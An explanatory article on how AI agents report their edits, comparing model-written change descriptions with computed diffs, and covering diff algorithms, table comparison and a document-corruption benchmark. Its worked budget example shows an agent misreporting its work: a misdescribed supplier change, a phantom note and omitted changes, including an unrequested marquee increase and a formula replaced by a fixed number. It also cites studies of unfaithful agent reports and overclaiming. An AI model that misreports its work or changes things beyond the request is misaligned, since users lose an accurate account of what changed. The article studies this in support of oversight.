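# Model-written change descriptions and computed diffs: reporting what an AI agent changed

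## What are a computed diff and a model-written change description?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by acting on the material directly, for example by editing and saving files. It often takes many steps that nobody watches, so the person who set the task needs to know afterwards what changed. The model can describe its changes in ordinary sentences. Alternatively, a conventional program with no language model involved can compare the file before and after the changes and list every difference.

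Software developers routinely read lists of differences, but many of the people who now hand work to agents do not. A typical user owns the material (a budget, a contract, a membership list) and has to answer for it, but reads neither code nor version histories. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) points out that spreadsheets are awkward for such users because an agent's decisions go straight into cells they are accountable for, while the formulas stay hidden behind the numbers they produce. To compare their own design with a typical spreadsheet agent, the researchers built one that edits the sheet and then writes a summary of what it did. This suggests that such users can usually expect a few sentences from the model.

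### The budget example

Suppose a user keeps an event budget in a spreadsheet and asks an agent to raise the catering rates by 5% and correct the supplier names. The agent changes seven cells.

| Record | Place | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | First catering rate | 40.00 | 42.00 |
| c2 | Second catering rate | 36.00 | 37.80 |
| c3 | Third catering rate | 52.00 | 54.60 |
| c4 | Supplier name | Brook Ctg | Brook Catering |
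| c5 | Supplier name | Brook Bakery | Brook Catering |
| c6 | Marquee hire | 500 | 525 |
| c7 | Total | a formula that adds up the costs | a fixed number equal to the current total |

The user asked for c1 to c4. Brook Bakery is a different firm from Brook Catering, so in c5 the agent put one supplier's name on another supplier's line. Marquee hire is not catering, and nobody asked for a change to how the budget calculates its total.

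The agent then reports:

- S1: "I raised all catering rates by 5%."
- S2: "I corrected the spelling of supplier names."
- S3: "I added a note dating the new rates."
- S4: "I checked the totals."

The budget contains no such note.

The *before-state* is a saved copy of the material from before the agent's work, and the *after-state* is a saved copy from afterwards. A *computed diff* is a list of differences that a program produces by comparing the two. Here, the program pairs up the cells and lists those whose contents differ. Each row of the table is a *change record*, an entry in the diff that gives the place, the old value and the new value. The agent's four sentences are a *change description*, a plain-language account of what changed, written here by a language model.

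Excel's Show Changes pane lists something close to change records. According to Microsoft's *Show changes made in a workbook*, each entry gives who made an edit, where, when and what they changed, and the pane also shows the cell's previous value. Excel builds this list by tracking edits as they happen rather than by comparing two saved copies, so a cell that the agent changed and then changed back could appear in the tracked history but not in a computed diff. Colored highlighting gives less information than either, because it shows where a change was made but not the old value. Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, highlights the cells it has changed and marks the sheets it has modified, but these marks clear once the user is done, according to Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (April 2026)* (2026).

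The agent's report differs from the diff in three ways. S2 describes c5 as a spelling correction, but c5 replaced one firm's name with another's. This is a *misdescription*, a real change that the description mentions but states wrongly. S3 is a *phantom change*, a change that the description reports but that never happened. Records c6 and c7 are *omissions*, real changes that the description does not mention. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) have similar terms in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, a study of the descriptions that agents attach to pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. They use "phantom changes" for descriptions that claim changes the code does not contain, and "scope understated" for descriptions that leave out significant ones.

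### Support and coverage

Two measures summarize how well a description matches a diff. *Support* is the share of a description's sentences that are true of the changes they describe. *Coverage* is the share of change records that the description mentions.

For the budget:

- support = 1 of 4 sentences, or 25%
- coverage = 5 of 7 change records, or about 71%

Only S1 counts towards support, so the score is 1 of 4. S2 does not count because a sentence must be true of every change it describes, and S2 is true of c4 but false of c5. S3 describes nothing real. S4 describes no change, so the diff neither supports it nor shows it to be false. (Leaving such sentences out of the count would give 1 of 3.) Coverage is 5 of 7, because S1 mentions c1, c2 and c3, and S2 mentions c4 and c5. A change counts as covered even if it is described incorrectly, so c5 is included although S2 gives the user the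 wrong idea of it. The report describes only four of the seven changes correctly.

Both measures follow *Re3* (Ruan, Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2024), a study of how authors revise scientific papers. "Factuality" is the percentage of summary sentences that accurately refer to actual edits, and "comprehensiveness" is how much of the editing the summary covers. The researchers calculated both by linking each summary sentence to the edits it describes. Summaries by GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 96% on factuality but only 79% on comprehensiveness, while summaries written by people scored 100% and 99%.

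This is why both measures are needed. If the agent had written only S1, support would be 1 of 1, but coverage would fall to 3 of 7. An agent could also get full scores on both by writing one accurate sentence per changed cell, but then the description would be as long as the diff and no easier to read.

Vague sentences make the counting harder. Ruan and colleagues give the example of a summary that mentions "grammar corrections", which nobody can confidently match to particular edits. "I updated the budget as requested" has a similar problem. It loosely mentions all seven changes but gives the user no information about any of them. A sensible rule is that a sentence mentions a record only if someone with the diff could use the sentence to identify that record. S2 passes because c4 and c5 are the only changes to supplier names.

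Neither measure takes account of how much a change matters, and in the budget the two omissions may well matter most, much more than the phantom note about dates. The marquee rise (c6) adds a cost that the user did not ask for and has no reason to expect. The lost formula (c7) does no visible harm at first, because the fixed number is the right total at that moment. But if the user renegotiates a catering rate next month, the total will not change. And if the user notices the marquee error and changes the figure back to 500, the total will still include the extra 25.

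An agent could plausibly overwrite a formula with its result. *SkillSpec* (2026), a paper on automatically improving agents' written instructions, prints a set of instructions developed on SpreadsheetBench, a collection of spreadsheet tasks. Under one version, the agent was to write the computed result into the cell instead of a formula when in doubt. The stricter revision that replaced it included a warning against leaving a bare formula in a cell just because the request used the word "formula". An uncalculated formula would fail the test because a program that reads the file without running a spreadsheet engine cannot tell it from an empty cell. Writing results instead of formulas suits the benchmark, but it would be a bad habit in a budget that somebody has to keep using.

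A list of changes is a good defense against this error. When Microsoft introduced Show Changes, it gave the example of a colleague accidentally overwriting a formula to show what the feature helps people catch.

### Claims about actions

Unlike the other three sentences, S4 ("I checked the totals") describes an action that changes no cells. The after-state is the same whether or not the agent checked the totals, so comparing the two copies cannot show whether it did.

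Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, note that a work report covers more than the finished files. It also describes executions and past states, such as whether a command ran or which version of the code a test checked. Evidence for these claims must come from a record of the agent's actions. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files, then compared what the agents said they had read with a transcript of every tool call (each request by the model to open, search or edit something). If nothing from a file reached the model, a claim to have read that file in full is false, even if the finished review is good.

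For the budget, a transcript could show whether the agent read the total cell after changing the rates, or added up the costs again, but it might not settle whether that counts as having "checked" the totals. S4 could also be true and still mislead. The fixed number in c7 equals the correct sum, so a check of the arithmetic would have passed, and a user who reads "I checked the totals" has less reason to click on the cell and find that the formula is gone.

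Actions outside the file raise the same difficulty. If the agent had also emailed Brook Catering to confirm the new rates, a comparison of two copies of the budget would not show the email, even though it might be important.

### What each form of report offers

The main thing in favor of a description is that people can read it. S1 covers three change records in seven words, and it gives the pattern behind them, which a reader of the diff would have to work out by dividing 42 by 40 and so on down the column. A description can also give a purpose. If the agent had written that it raised the rates to match the caterer's new price list, the user would have learned something that no comparison could produce, since the reason is in neither copy of the budget. (Whether the stated reason was the real one is a separate question, and the diff cannot answer it.)

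This description contains an unusual number of errors for illustration, so it isn't representative. Published error rates vary widely with what researchers count. Gong and colleagues classed 1.7% of 23,247 agent-written pull requests as clearly inconsistent with their code, while Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of 435 work reports. Users have trouble spotting a wrong description because it reads just like a right one. In this example, nothing in the wording of S2 or S3 distinguishes them from S1.

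A computed diff does not have this weakness, but it is complete only for what the program compared. The seven records above come from comparing the cells' contents, including formulas. A program that compared only the displayed numbers would also list the total as changed, because the costs went up, but the entry would look the same as if the formula were still there and had recalculated normally. The user could not tell from the list that the formula was gone, which is the most troublesome change in the budget.

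Excel's tracked history is also incomplete. According to Microsoft's *Get help with Show Changes in Excel*, the pane covers cell values and formulas, including moving, sorting and deleting cells, but currently omits formatting, chart edits, PivotTable operations, and hiding or filtering cells. If an agent hid the marquee row, the pane would have no entry for it. Some entries also lack the previous value, which can happen when code such as an add-in made the edit. This could matter for agents in particular because some, including the one Sabouri and colleagues built, run as Excel add-ins.

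A list of changes can also be too long to check easily. Seven records fit on a screen, but an agent can change hundreds of cells at once. Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (November 2026)* (2026) describes a new feature, now reaching users who test early versions, that groups Copilot's edits into summary cards because checking them one at a time is slow. Even a short list can be hard to interpret. Sabouri and colleagues first tested a prototype that highlighted all the cells affected by each step, and four of their eight participants remarked that they still couldn't see the logic behind the new values. They could click a cell to see its formula, but doing that across a large range was impractical.

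One response is to have the program group changes into larger entries. A *semantic diff* is a computed diff whose entries are meaningful units, such as one formula applied to a column, instead of characters or cells. *ChARLES* (2024), a system that compares two versions of a data table, builds each entry from a condition, which identifies the rows that changed, and a transformation, which describes what happened to a chosen number in them. It is designed to produce short, readable summaries that cover all or most of the changes, and to favor round figures, so a 5% salary increase makes a better entry than one of 2.479%. Applied to the budget, the same idea would combine c1, c2 and c3 into a single entry, "catering rates multiplied by 1.05". Marquee hire also rose by exactly 5%, so a program that searches for the simplest rule could put all four rates under one entry, "catering and marquee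 rates multiplied by 1.05", and a user reading it would see at once that the agent had gone too far.

Another response is to keep the description but have the model write it from the change records. Excel already offers a version of this, in which users can ask Copilot to summarize the edits to a workbook, including Copilot's own. Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel* states that Copilot reports only changes available in the tracked history, and directs users to Show Changes to inspect that history themselves. Users still have to find the entries behind each sentence. An *anchor*, which is a link from a sentence to the change records it describes, removes that step. For instance, S1 would link to c1, c2 and c3.

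## How is a diff computed, and what can it show?

A program lists what changed in a document by first finding what stayed the same. It splits the old and new copies into units, such as lines or words, and looks for units that appear in both copies in the same order. It counts any units left over in the old copy as deleted and any left over in the new copy as inserted.

### Comparing text

Suppose a contract says "Payment is due in 30 days" and an agent changes this to "Payment is due within 14 days". A *subsequence* of a sentence is what remains when you cross out some of its words and leave the rest in order. A *longest common subsequence* of two sentences is the longest sequence of words that is a subsequence of both. Here it is "Payment is due days". A diff program keeps those four words, deletes "in" and "30", and inserts "within" and "14".

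Myers (1986), in *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations*, gives the general count. If the before-state has N units, the after-state has M units and their longest common subsequence has L, then the program deletes N − L units and inserts M − L. The total number of edits is

D = N + M − 2L

For the contract, D is 6 + 6 − 8 = 4 word edits. N and M are fixed, so D is smallest when L is largest. Finding the longest common subsequence is therefore the same problem as finding the *shortest edit script*, the shortest list of deletions and insertions that turns one text into the other.

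A person can see the four shared words at a glance, but a program needs a procedure that works on any pair of texts. Hunt and McIlroy (1976), in *An Algorithm for Differential File Comparison*, describe the original Unix program called diff, and begin with a simple method that fills in a grid. Each cell P(i, j) holds the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i units of the before-state and the first j units of the after-state. The rules are:

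- If i or j is 0, P(i, j) = 0.
- If unit i of the before-state equals unit j of the after-state, P(i, j) = P(i − 1, j − 1) + 1.
- Otherwise, P(i, j) is the larger of P(i − 1, j) and P(i, j − 1).

For the contract, with the old sentence down the side and the new one along the top, the grid looks like this:

| | Payment | is | due | within | 14 | days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payment** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
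| **is** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **due** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **in** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **30** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **days** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The bottom right cell gives L = 4. The program then works back from that cell to find which matches produced the 4, and keeps those words.

The grid has N × M cells, so two 5,000-line files need 25 million cells. Hunt and McIlroy saved time by looking only at matches that could make the common subsequence longer. Myers treats the comparison as a route across the grid, in which a diagonal step keeps a matching unit and every other step is an edit that deletes or inserts one unit. His algorithm looks for a route with no edits, then one edit, then two, and stops at the first route that reaches the far corner. This is fast when the two copies are similar, as they usually are after a few changes to a long document.

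A simpler method, reading down both files until they differ and then skipping to the next matching line, can match the wrong lines, as *A File Comparison Program* shows. If a programmer adds a new procedure at the top of a file, the next matching lines may be the blank ones at the end of the first procedure in each file. The program lines up the files there, meets the same mismatch at the next procedure, and can repeat the mistake through the rest of the file.

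The result also depends on the unit of comparison. A line-by-line diff shows the contract sentence as one deletion and one insertion, and the reader has to spot the new number. A character-by-character diff needs eight edits and treats the letters of "in" as unchanged inside "within". Two sets of edits are equally short, because "within" contains two i's and the program can keep either one. Words are probably the best unit for contracts, since people negotiate over words and figures.

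### Tables, records and nested documents

Tables have their own version of the misalignment problem. Take a membership list with 200 rows, numbered 1001 to 1200, and suppose an agent inserts a new member, 1201, at the top. A program that matches rows by position compares these pairs:

| Position | Before-state | After-state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1001 | 1201 |
| 2 | 1002 | 1001 |
| 3 | 1003 | 1002 |
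| … | … | … |
| 200 | 1200 | 1199 |
| 201 | (empty) | 1200 |

All 200 original positions now hold a different member, and there is one extra row at the bottom, so the diff has 201 entries for a single change. Each entry is correct about its position, but the list is useless to anyone who wants to know how the membership changed.

The usual remedy is to match rows by a *key*, a value that identifies a record regardless of its position. Here, the program looks up each membership number in both copies. It lists a record as added if its number appears only in the after-state, and as deleted if the number appears only in the before-state. If the number appears in both, the program compares the two records. The diff then has one entry, for the new member. It would still have one entry if the agent had also sorted the list by surname, unless the program also compares row order.

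A good key must be unique, and the agent must not have changed it. Supplier names would make a bad key for the event budget from the previous section. The agent changed two of them, so the program would report Brook Ctg and Brook Bakery as deleted and find two new rows with the same key, Brook Catering. When a table has no reliable key, the program can treat each row as a line of text and use the longest common subsequence. That handles the inserted member well, but an edited row will look like one row deleted and another inserted, and sorting the table will produce a long list of deletions and insertions.

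When a user inserts a row, a spreadsheet adjusts the references in the formulas below it, so a formula that multiplied B2 by C2 now multiplies B3 by C3. If the membership list had a column of such formulas, a program comparing their text would flag 200 of them as changed, even if the keys matched every row correctly. The program can avoid this by storing references relative to the formula's cell, for example as "the two cells to the left".

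Once the program has paired up the records, it compares them field by field. For each difference, it writes a change record with the record's key, the field, the old value and the new value. The program needs rules for when two values count as equal. Treating 40 and 40.00 as equal keeps trivial differences out of the diff of a price list, but treating 007 and 7 as equal would hide a changed product code.

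Contracts, settings files and computer programs have parts nested inside other parts, so a diff tool can compare them as trees. It matches the top-level sections, then the clauses within each pair of sections, and so on. The diff can then give each change's location, such as "Section 4, payment terms, days: 30 to 14", instead of only a line number. Tree comparison can also count changes in units that people recognize. Ataraxy Labs gives an example from its own code in which a line-by-line diff has 238 added lines. Its comparison tool, sem, compares named parts such as functions and settings, and lists 32 added, 10 modified and 3 deleted.

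### What the diff guarantees

A correct diff comes with an exact guarantee: applying it to the before-state reproduces the after-state, for the features that the program compared. Hunt and McIlroy illustrate this with two short files, whose lines are

- a b c d e f g
- w a b x y z e

Their program turns the first file into the second with three instructions: add w at the start, replace c and d with x, y and z, and delete f and g. The output includes both the old and new lines, so a user can run the instructions backwards to recover the original.

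A diff is easy to test because a program can apply it to a copy of the before-state and check that the result matches the after-state. Nobody can run that test on a description such as "I corrected the spelling of supplier names", because it doesn't specify which cells to edit or what to put in them.

Shortcuts in the comparison can make a diff miss a change. To save memory, the 1976 program replaced each line with a short numerical code. Two different lines could occasionally get the same code, so a changed line could have looked unchanged. Hunt and McIlroy therefore had the program check every apparent match against the original lines before reporting.

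The words "for the features that the program compared" matter a great deal in a spreadsheet. In the budget, the agent replaced the formula for the total with a fixed number (record c7). A spreadsheet file can hold both a formula and its latest result, so a program can compare either:

| What the program compares | Entry for the total |
|---|---|
| Displayed values | old total → new total |
| Formulas | formula that adds up the costs → fixed number |

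The diff of displayed values misses c7 because the entry looks like the result of a working formula recalculating. If the agent had replaced the formula without changing any costs, the displayed total would have stayed the same and this diff would have been empty.

Comparing formulas catches c7 but can miss other changes. If a budget converts prices with an exchange rate from an outside source, its results can change while every formula stays the same. A good diff program compares both formulas and values, and tells the user which other features it left out, such as comments, number formats and hidden rows. Otherwise the user could easily take an empty diff as proof that nothing changed.

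### Limits of a correct diff

The shortest edit script may not match what the agent did. An agent could delete the whole payment clause and write a new one that happens to reuse most of the words, and the diff would still show four word edits. A diff also omits intermediate steps. *The Past Still Matters* (2025), which proposes a system for tracking versions of data tables, points out that a table may go through several dependent changes between two stable versions. In its example, one user changes the contents of a column and another then corrects the header to match. Comparing the first and last copies shows both differences but not that one led to the other. Most users care more about the end result than the steps, but the steps matter if, for example, the agent emptied a shared sheet for ten minutes before refilling it.

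Moved text is hard to read in a diff because neither Myers's edit scripts nor the original diff has an instruction for moving something. Suppose a contract has paragraphs A, B, C and D, and the agent moves B to the end. The longest common subsequence is A, C, D, so the shortest edit script has 4 + 4 − (2 × 3) = 2 edits, which delete B from its old place and insert it in the new one. If the agent also changed 30 days to 14 inside B, a paragraph-level diff would still show one deletion and one insertion. A reader who recognizes the paragraph and assumes it only moved will miss the new deadline.

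Some diff programs look for moved text. The encyclopedia article *File comparison* credits Paul Heckel with a 1978 algorithm that identifies most moved blocks of text. After finding a move, the program should compare the block word by word with its original and list any edits inside it separately from the move.

A diff also marks trivial and serious changes the same way. Replacing "in" with "within" and replacing "30" with "14" each take one deletion and one insertion, but the second shortens the payment deadline by 16 days. Inserting "not" into a clause is a one-word edit that can reverse its meaning. The number of edits is therefore a poor guide to which changes need attention.

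A diff can spread one simple change over many entries. *Identifying and Summarizing Systematic Code Changes via Rule Inference* (2013) gives the example of a change to a program's locking protocol, the rules that stop different parts of the software from interfering with each other. A programmer would think of this as one change, but diff shows it as additions and deletions scattered across files.

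A diff does not show why a change was made. *A Human-Centric Approach to Program Understanding* (Buse, 2010) separates "What" information, which summarizes a change, from "Why" information, such as the bug the change was meant to fix. Buse expected software to be able to generate most of the "What" information but little of the "Why" information.

### Making a diff readable without free writing

A conventional program can shorten and clarify a diff without a language model. It can leave out minor entries, group similar ones, put entries into fixed sentences, or look for a rule that explains many of them. But the filtered or grouped version keeps the full guarantee only if the user can expand it to see every change record.

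#### Filtering

Filtering needs a measure of importance, and the measure can be wrong. *On Automatically Generating Commit Messages via Summarization of Source Code Changes*, by Cortés-Coy, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues, presents ChangeScribe, a tool that describes changes to Java programs. ChangeScribe scores each class (a self-contained unit of code) by the number of methods outside it that refer to it, divided by the total number of methods in the change. The developer sets a threshold, and the tool leaves out classes that score below it.

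In one example, the unfiltered message covers edits to a controller, edits to its test and a new stub class (a simple stand-in used for testing). With the threshold at 17%, the message covers only the controller. This might suit a programmer in a hurry, but it leaves out the new class.

A similar score would work badly for the budget. Before the agent's edits, the total referred to each cost, so every cost had at least one cell depending on it. Presumably nothing referred to the total, since it was the last line. A filter that ranked cells by how many others depend on them would therefore put the lost formula at the bottom of the list, tied with the supplier names. A better filter for spreadsheets would always show certain kinds of change, such as a formula becoming a fixed number, and show how many other entries it had hidden.

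#### Grouping by operation

A semantic diff of the budget lists the changes to the three catering rates as one entry, "multiplied by 1.05". Galois' *Understanding Changes to Software* outlines how to do this for code by comparing versions of the program as trees, grouping similar differences, and then extracting a pattern that represents each group.

The program can check a numerical group exactly. Multiplying 40, 36 and 52 by 1.05 gives the new values of 42, 37.80 and 54.60, so the entry loses no information as long as it also names the three cells. Grouping is riskier when the operation is vague. "Replaced text in 2 supplier names" is true of both c4 and c5, but it puts a corrected abbreviation and a switch to a different firm under one heading. The user would have to open the group to find the error, and a routine-sounding heading gives them little reason to open it. The program could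 reduce the risk by showing old and new values whenever a group is small, or by grouping text changes only when they replace the same old text with the same new text.

#### Fixed sentence templates

A template is a sentence with blanks that the program fills from the change records. A simple one for the budget would be "Changed [place] from [old value] to [new value]", which gives "Changed marquee hire from 500 to 525". ChangeScribe has templates for changes such as renaming a class, adding a method or changing a parameter's type. It gets the details from a tree comparison of the two versions.

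A program that fills in templates won't make up a change, provided that the underlying record is right and the template adds nothing to it. Some of ChangeScribe's templates do add an interpretation. The message in the example above opens with the claim that the methods in the change "indicate that a new feature is planned". The tool includes this sentence when empty or placeholder methods make up a large enough share of the change. Here those methods probably came from the testing stub, in which case they weren't a sign of a new feature. The filtered message keeps the sentence but leaves out the stub, so the reader can't see what prompted it.

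Cortés-Coy and colleagues tested the messages with 23 developers, who compared them with the original programmers' messages for 50 real changes. The developers studied each diff and wrote their own message before judging the other two. The researchers threw out 12 of the 119 evaluations because the developer's own message contained incorrect information, and the remaining 107 gave these ratings:

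| Rating | Original messages | ChangeScribe messages |
|---|---|---|
| Missing essential information | 40% | 16% |
| No unnecessary information | 86% | 25% |
| Easy to read and understand | 71% | 39% |

ChangeScribe's messages left out much less than the originals, but they averaged 43 lines, compared with 5 for the originals. Developers still preferred them in 62% of cases for large changes and 54% for small ones. The researchers had set the filter to favor completeness over brevity, so a stricter threshold would presumably have produced shorter but less complete messages. The originals were also fairly easy to improve on, since busy programmers often write very little.

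*Automatically documenting program changes* (Buse and Weimer, 2010) presents DeltaDoc, a tool that uses templates to describe how a change alters the software's behavior. The basic template is "if X, do Y instead of Z". DeltaDoc works out the conditions under which each statement in the old and new versions runs. It then reports the statements that were added, were removed or now run under different conditions, and groups them by condition.

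Descriptions in DeltaDoc's form could be very useful for formulas. Suppose a budget gives a 10% discount for more than 100 guests, and an agent changes "more than" to "at least" by adding an equals sign. A text diff would show one inserted character. DeltaDoc's form would give "If there are exactly 100 guests, charge 90% of the price instead of the full price". A budget holder could check that against the caterer's terms without reading the formula.

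The raw output of this technique can be too long to use, so DeltaDoc shortens it in steps, many of which discard information. Buse chose a limit of 10 lines after studying 1,000 messages by programmers; the average diff was over 35 lines. A large change can therefore lose more information than a small one. Cortés-Coy and colleagues note that for very large changes, DeltaDoc describes each method separately and ignores possible dependencies between them.

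A tool of this kind also has to be able to work out how the material behaves. *Why is there a preprocessor?*, a note by people who tried to run DeltaDoc, reports that DeltaDoc couldn't handle several Java constructs, so they disabled the lines containing them before running it. If a change fell on one of those lines, the description couldn't include it. A spreadsheet tool could likewise fail to analyze a function it doesn't support, and should then show the old and new formulas instead.

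#### Inferring a rule

Rule inference goes a step beyond grouping, because the program has to discover both the operation and the set of records it applies to. *ChARLES* does this for numerical columns. It fits a straight-line formula to the whole column, then clusters the rows by how far they fall from the line, looking for groups that other columns can describe. It fits a new formula within each group and ranks the resulting summaries by

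Score = α × accuracy + (1 − α) × interpretability

Accuracy depends on how close the summary's predictions are to the real after-state. Interpretability is higher when the summary has fewer rules, simpler conditions and rounder numbers. The weight α is 0.5 unless the user changes it.

The worked example compares the bonuses of nine employees in 2016 and 2017. Seven of the bonuses changed, and three rules account for every change:

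- Employees with a PhD got 5% more than last year's bonus, plus $1,000.
- Employees with a master's degree and at least three years' service got 4% more, plus $800.
- Employees with a master's degree and less service got 3% more, plus $400.

The two employees with only a bachelor's degree got no increase. *ChARLES* contrasts these rules with a shorter summary, that everyone got about 6% more, which is easier to read but inaccurate. Six of the nine employees got between 9% and 10% more, two got no increase, and only one got about 6%. A user who read only the shorter summary would be wrong about almost everyone's bonus and wouldn't know that education was related to it.

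Even a rule that fits perfectly may not be the one that somebody applied. In 2016 every bonus was exactly 10% of salary, and salaries didn't change, so "5% more than last year's bonus, plus $1,000" gives the same result as "10.5% of salary, plus $1,000". The two policies would give different results as soon as somebody got a raise, but comparing the two tables can't show which one was applied. The researchers acknowledge that a summary may not match the true explanation, for example when outside factors caused the change, and present it as a source of hypotheses.

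The method also assumes that both tables have the same rows and columns and that only numbers changed. In the budget, it could find the 5% rise, but it would report nothing about the supplier names or the lost formula. A user who saw only the inferred rule might reasonably think that the agent had done exactly what they asked.

A program can guard against this by applying the rule to the before-state and listing every place where the result differs from the after-state. Together, the rule and this list of exceptions give the same guarantee as the full diff. If the rule were exactly 6% for everyone, the list would include all nine bonuses, even the closest, which is off by $10. Applying the three longer rules and leaving everybody else unchanged would produce no exceptions.

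## What does a model work from when it describes its changes?

A model can write a change description from its own account of the task, from full copies of the material before and after, or from a computed diff. What the model reads affects which mistakes it is likely to make. For the event budget, the results might look like this:

| What the model reads | Possible description |
|---|---|
| The request, its plan and a record of its actions | "I raised the catering rates by 5%, corrected the supplier names and added a note dating the new rates." |
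| The before-state and after-state in full | "Catering rates are 5% higher, and the supplier names are now consistent." |
| The computed diff | "Four rates rose by 5%, two supplier names now read Brook Catering, and a fixed number has replaced the formula for the total." |

The description written from the plan mentions a note that isn't in the budget. The one written from the two copies avoids that error but omits the marquee rise and the lost formula. The one written from the diff covers all seven changes, but it gives no reason for any of them and doesn't warn the user that the marquee rise was outside the request.

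### The agent's own account

An agent usually writes its report at the end of the session in which it did the work. Its context (the text the model can read as it writes) then contains the user's request, any plan the agent made, and a record of its tool calls and their results. Writing the report from this context takes the least work, since nobody has to save a copy of the file or run a comparison.

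A plan lists what the agent intends to do, so an agent that describes its changes from its plan may report changes it never made. It may plan to add a note, then skip that step or get an error, and still report the note because it was in the plan.

The record of actions is better evidence than the plan, but it can also mislead. Suppose the agent does add the note, but a later step rewrites the whole sheet from a copy the agent read before adding it. The record correctly shows the agent adding the note, but the after-state doesn't contain it, so a report based on that record would include a phantom change.

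The record may also lack detail. If the agent changes one cell with a command such as "set marquee hire to 525", the record shows what it did. If the agent writes out the entire document again with its edits, the record holds the new text but doesn't mark which words changed. An accidental change anywhere in that text will go unreported unless the model compares the two versions.

### Two full copies

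Giving the model the before-state and after-state removes the dependence on the plan. But the model then has to find the differences itself, and it can easily miss some. Most of a document usually stays the same, so one changed figure may sit among thousands of identical words. Deletions are probably harder to spot, because the after-state has nothing in that place to notice. (AbsenceBench, a test that asks models what is missing from an edited text, measures this directly.)

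For *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) wrote a separate program for each type of document to score how closely the content of two documents matched. They also tried general-purpose measures, including asking GPT 5.4, one of the strongest models they tested, but none accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores. This is only indirect evidence, because a similarity score isn't a list of changes. Still, a model that had found every difference and judged its importance well would presumably have agreed more with the programs.

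### A computed diff

When a model works from a computed diff, a program has already found the differences and the model only has to describe them. The model can still leave some out or group them badly.

The usual weakness is that the description restates the diff. Because the diff contains no reasons, a language model may also invent a plausible reason. For example, it might explain a change to the budget report with "I updated the rates to reflect inflation" when the real reason was a new price list.

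A diff alone also doesn't include the user's request. All four rates went up by the same percentage, and the change records don't show that the user mentioned only catering. A model that had both the request and the diff could write "Marquee hire also rose by 5%, which you did not ask for", which would probably be the most useful sentence in the report.

### How much do models change by accident?

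The choice of source matters more because agents sometimes make edits they didn't intend. Laban and colleagues tested how well documents stay intact when a user gives a model one editing task after another. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation. It has 310 work environments, each with a real document of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), 5 to 10 possible editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks don't require.

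Each task comes with an instruction that reverses it. In one example, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it then merges those files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original content, so the researchers could measure damage without writing a correct answer for every task. They chained ten round trips, for a total of 20 interactions, and ran the test on 19 models.

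To compare the result with the original, a program first parses both documents into meaningful parts. For a recipe, these are the ingredients, the steps and the tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply. This comparison is close to a semantic diff, but it also produces a score.

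A score of 100 means that all the content survived. The three strongest models, with an older one for comparison, scored as follows:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The top three models lost about 25% on average by the end, and all 19 models lost about 50% on average. Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models handling it almost without loss. The researchers counted a model as ready for a domain if it scored at least 98 after 20 interactions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was ready for only 11 of the 52 domains.

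The two-interaction column is the better guide for someone who asks for a single edit, and the losses in it are much smaller. Losses also grow with document size. GPT 5.4 finished with a score of 91.4 on 1,000-token documents but only 59.9 on 10,000-token ones.

The damage came mostly from large, infrequent failures, although the averages make it look gradual. Round trips that lost at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the total loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one such failure in 38% of its runs. A user's first several edits could therefore go well and the next one could badly damage the document.

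The type of damage also matters for reporting. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly corrupted it, keeping the right number of items but introducing errors in them. A person skimming a recipe might notice that the butter was missing, but would more easily overlook a change from 200 g to 800 g.

#### What this implies for reports

The models in the study were not asked to report their changes, so the study can't show how many of these errors a report would have omitted. But it suggests one way omissions arise. Suppose a model reformats a recipe and accidentally changes the amount of butter. Its plan was to reformat the recipe, and its record shows that it wrote out a reformatted one, so a report based on either will mention only the reformatting. The model could report the change to the butter only if it compared its output with the original or received the result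 of such a comparison from a program.

Some of the damage may have been deliberate. A model might knowingly shorten a section to save effort and then admit it when asked. The inference applies only to errors that the model made and never detected.

In the main experiment, the models had no tools and had to write out each modified file in full, so they had many chances to alter something by mistake. When the researchers gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, all four did worse, by an average of 6 points, even though an agent with tools can change one line and leave the rest alone. GPT 5.4 fell only from 71.5 to 68.3. The models still often chose to write files out themselves instead of using code. GPT 4.1 relied on code alone in 10% of cases and GPT 5.4 in 45%.

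That was a basic setup, and commercial products may do better. After the paper drew attention, Microsoft, which employs its authors, published *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which describes the benchmark as a stress test and says the simplified setup does not represent production systems. It reports a loss of 19–34% for strong models, and under 1% for Python. It also notes that the measure of corruption did not include task completion or user satisfaction. Microsoft says production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and tools built for particular kinds of work.

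This is a fair objection to using 25% as an estimate for everyday products. It is a weaker objection to the point about reports, which holds for any undetected error, however rare. If a verification loop compares the two copies, the product already has the information needed for a good report.

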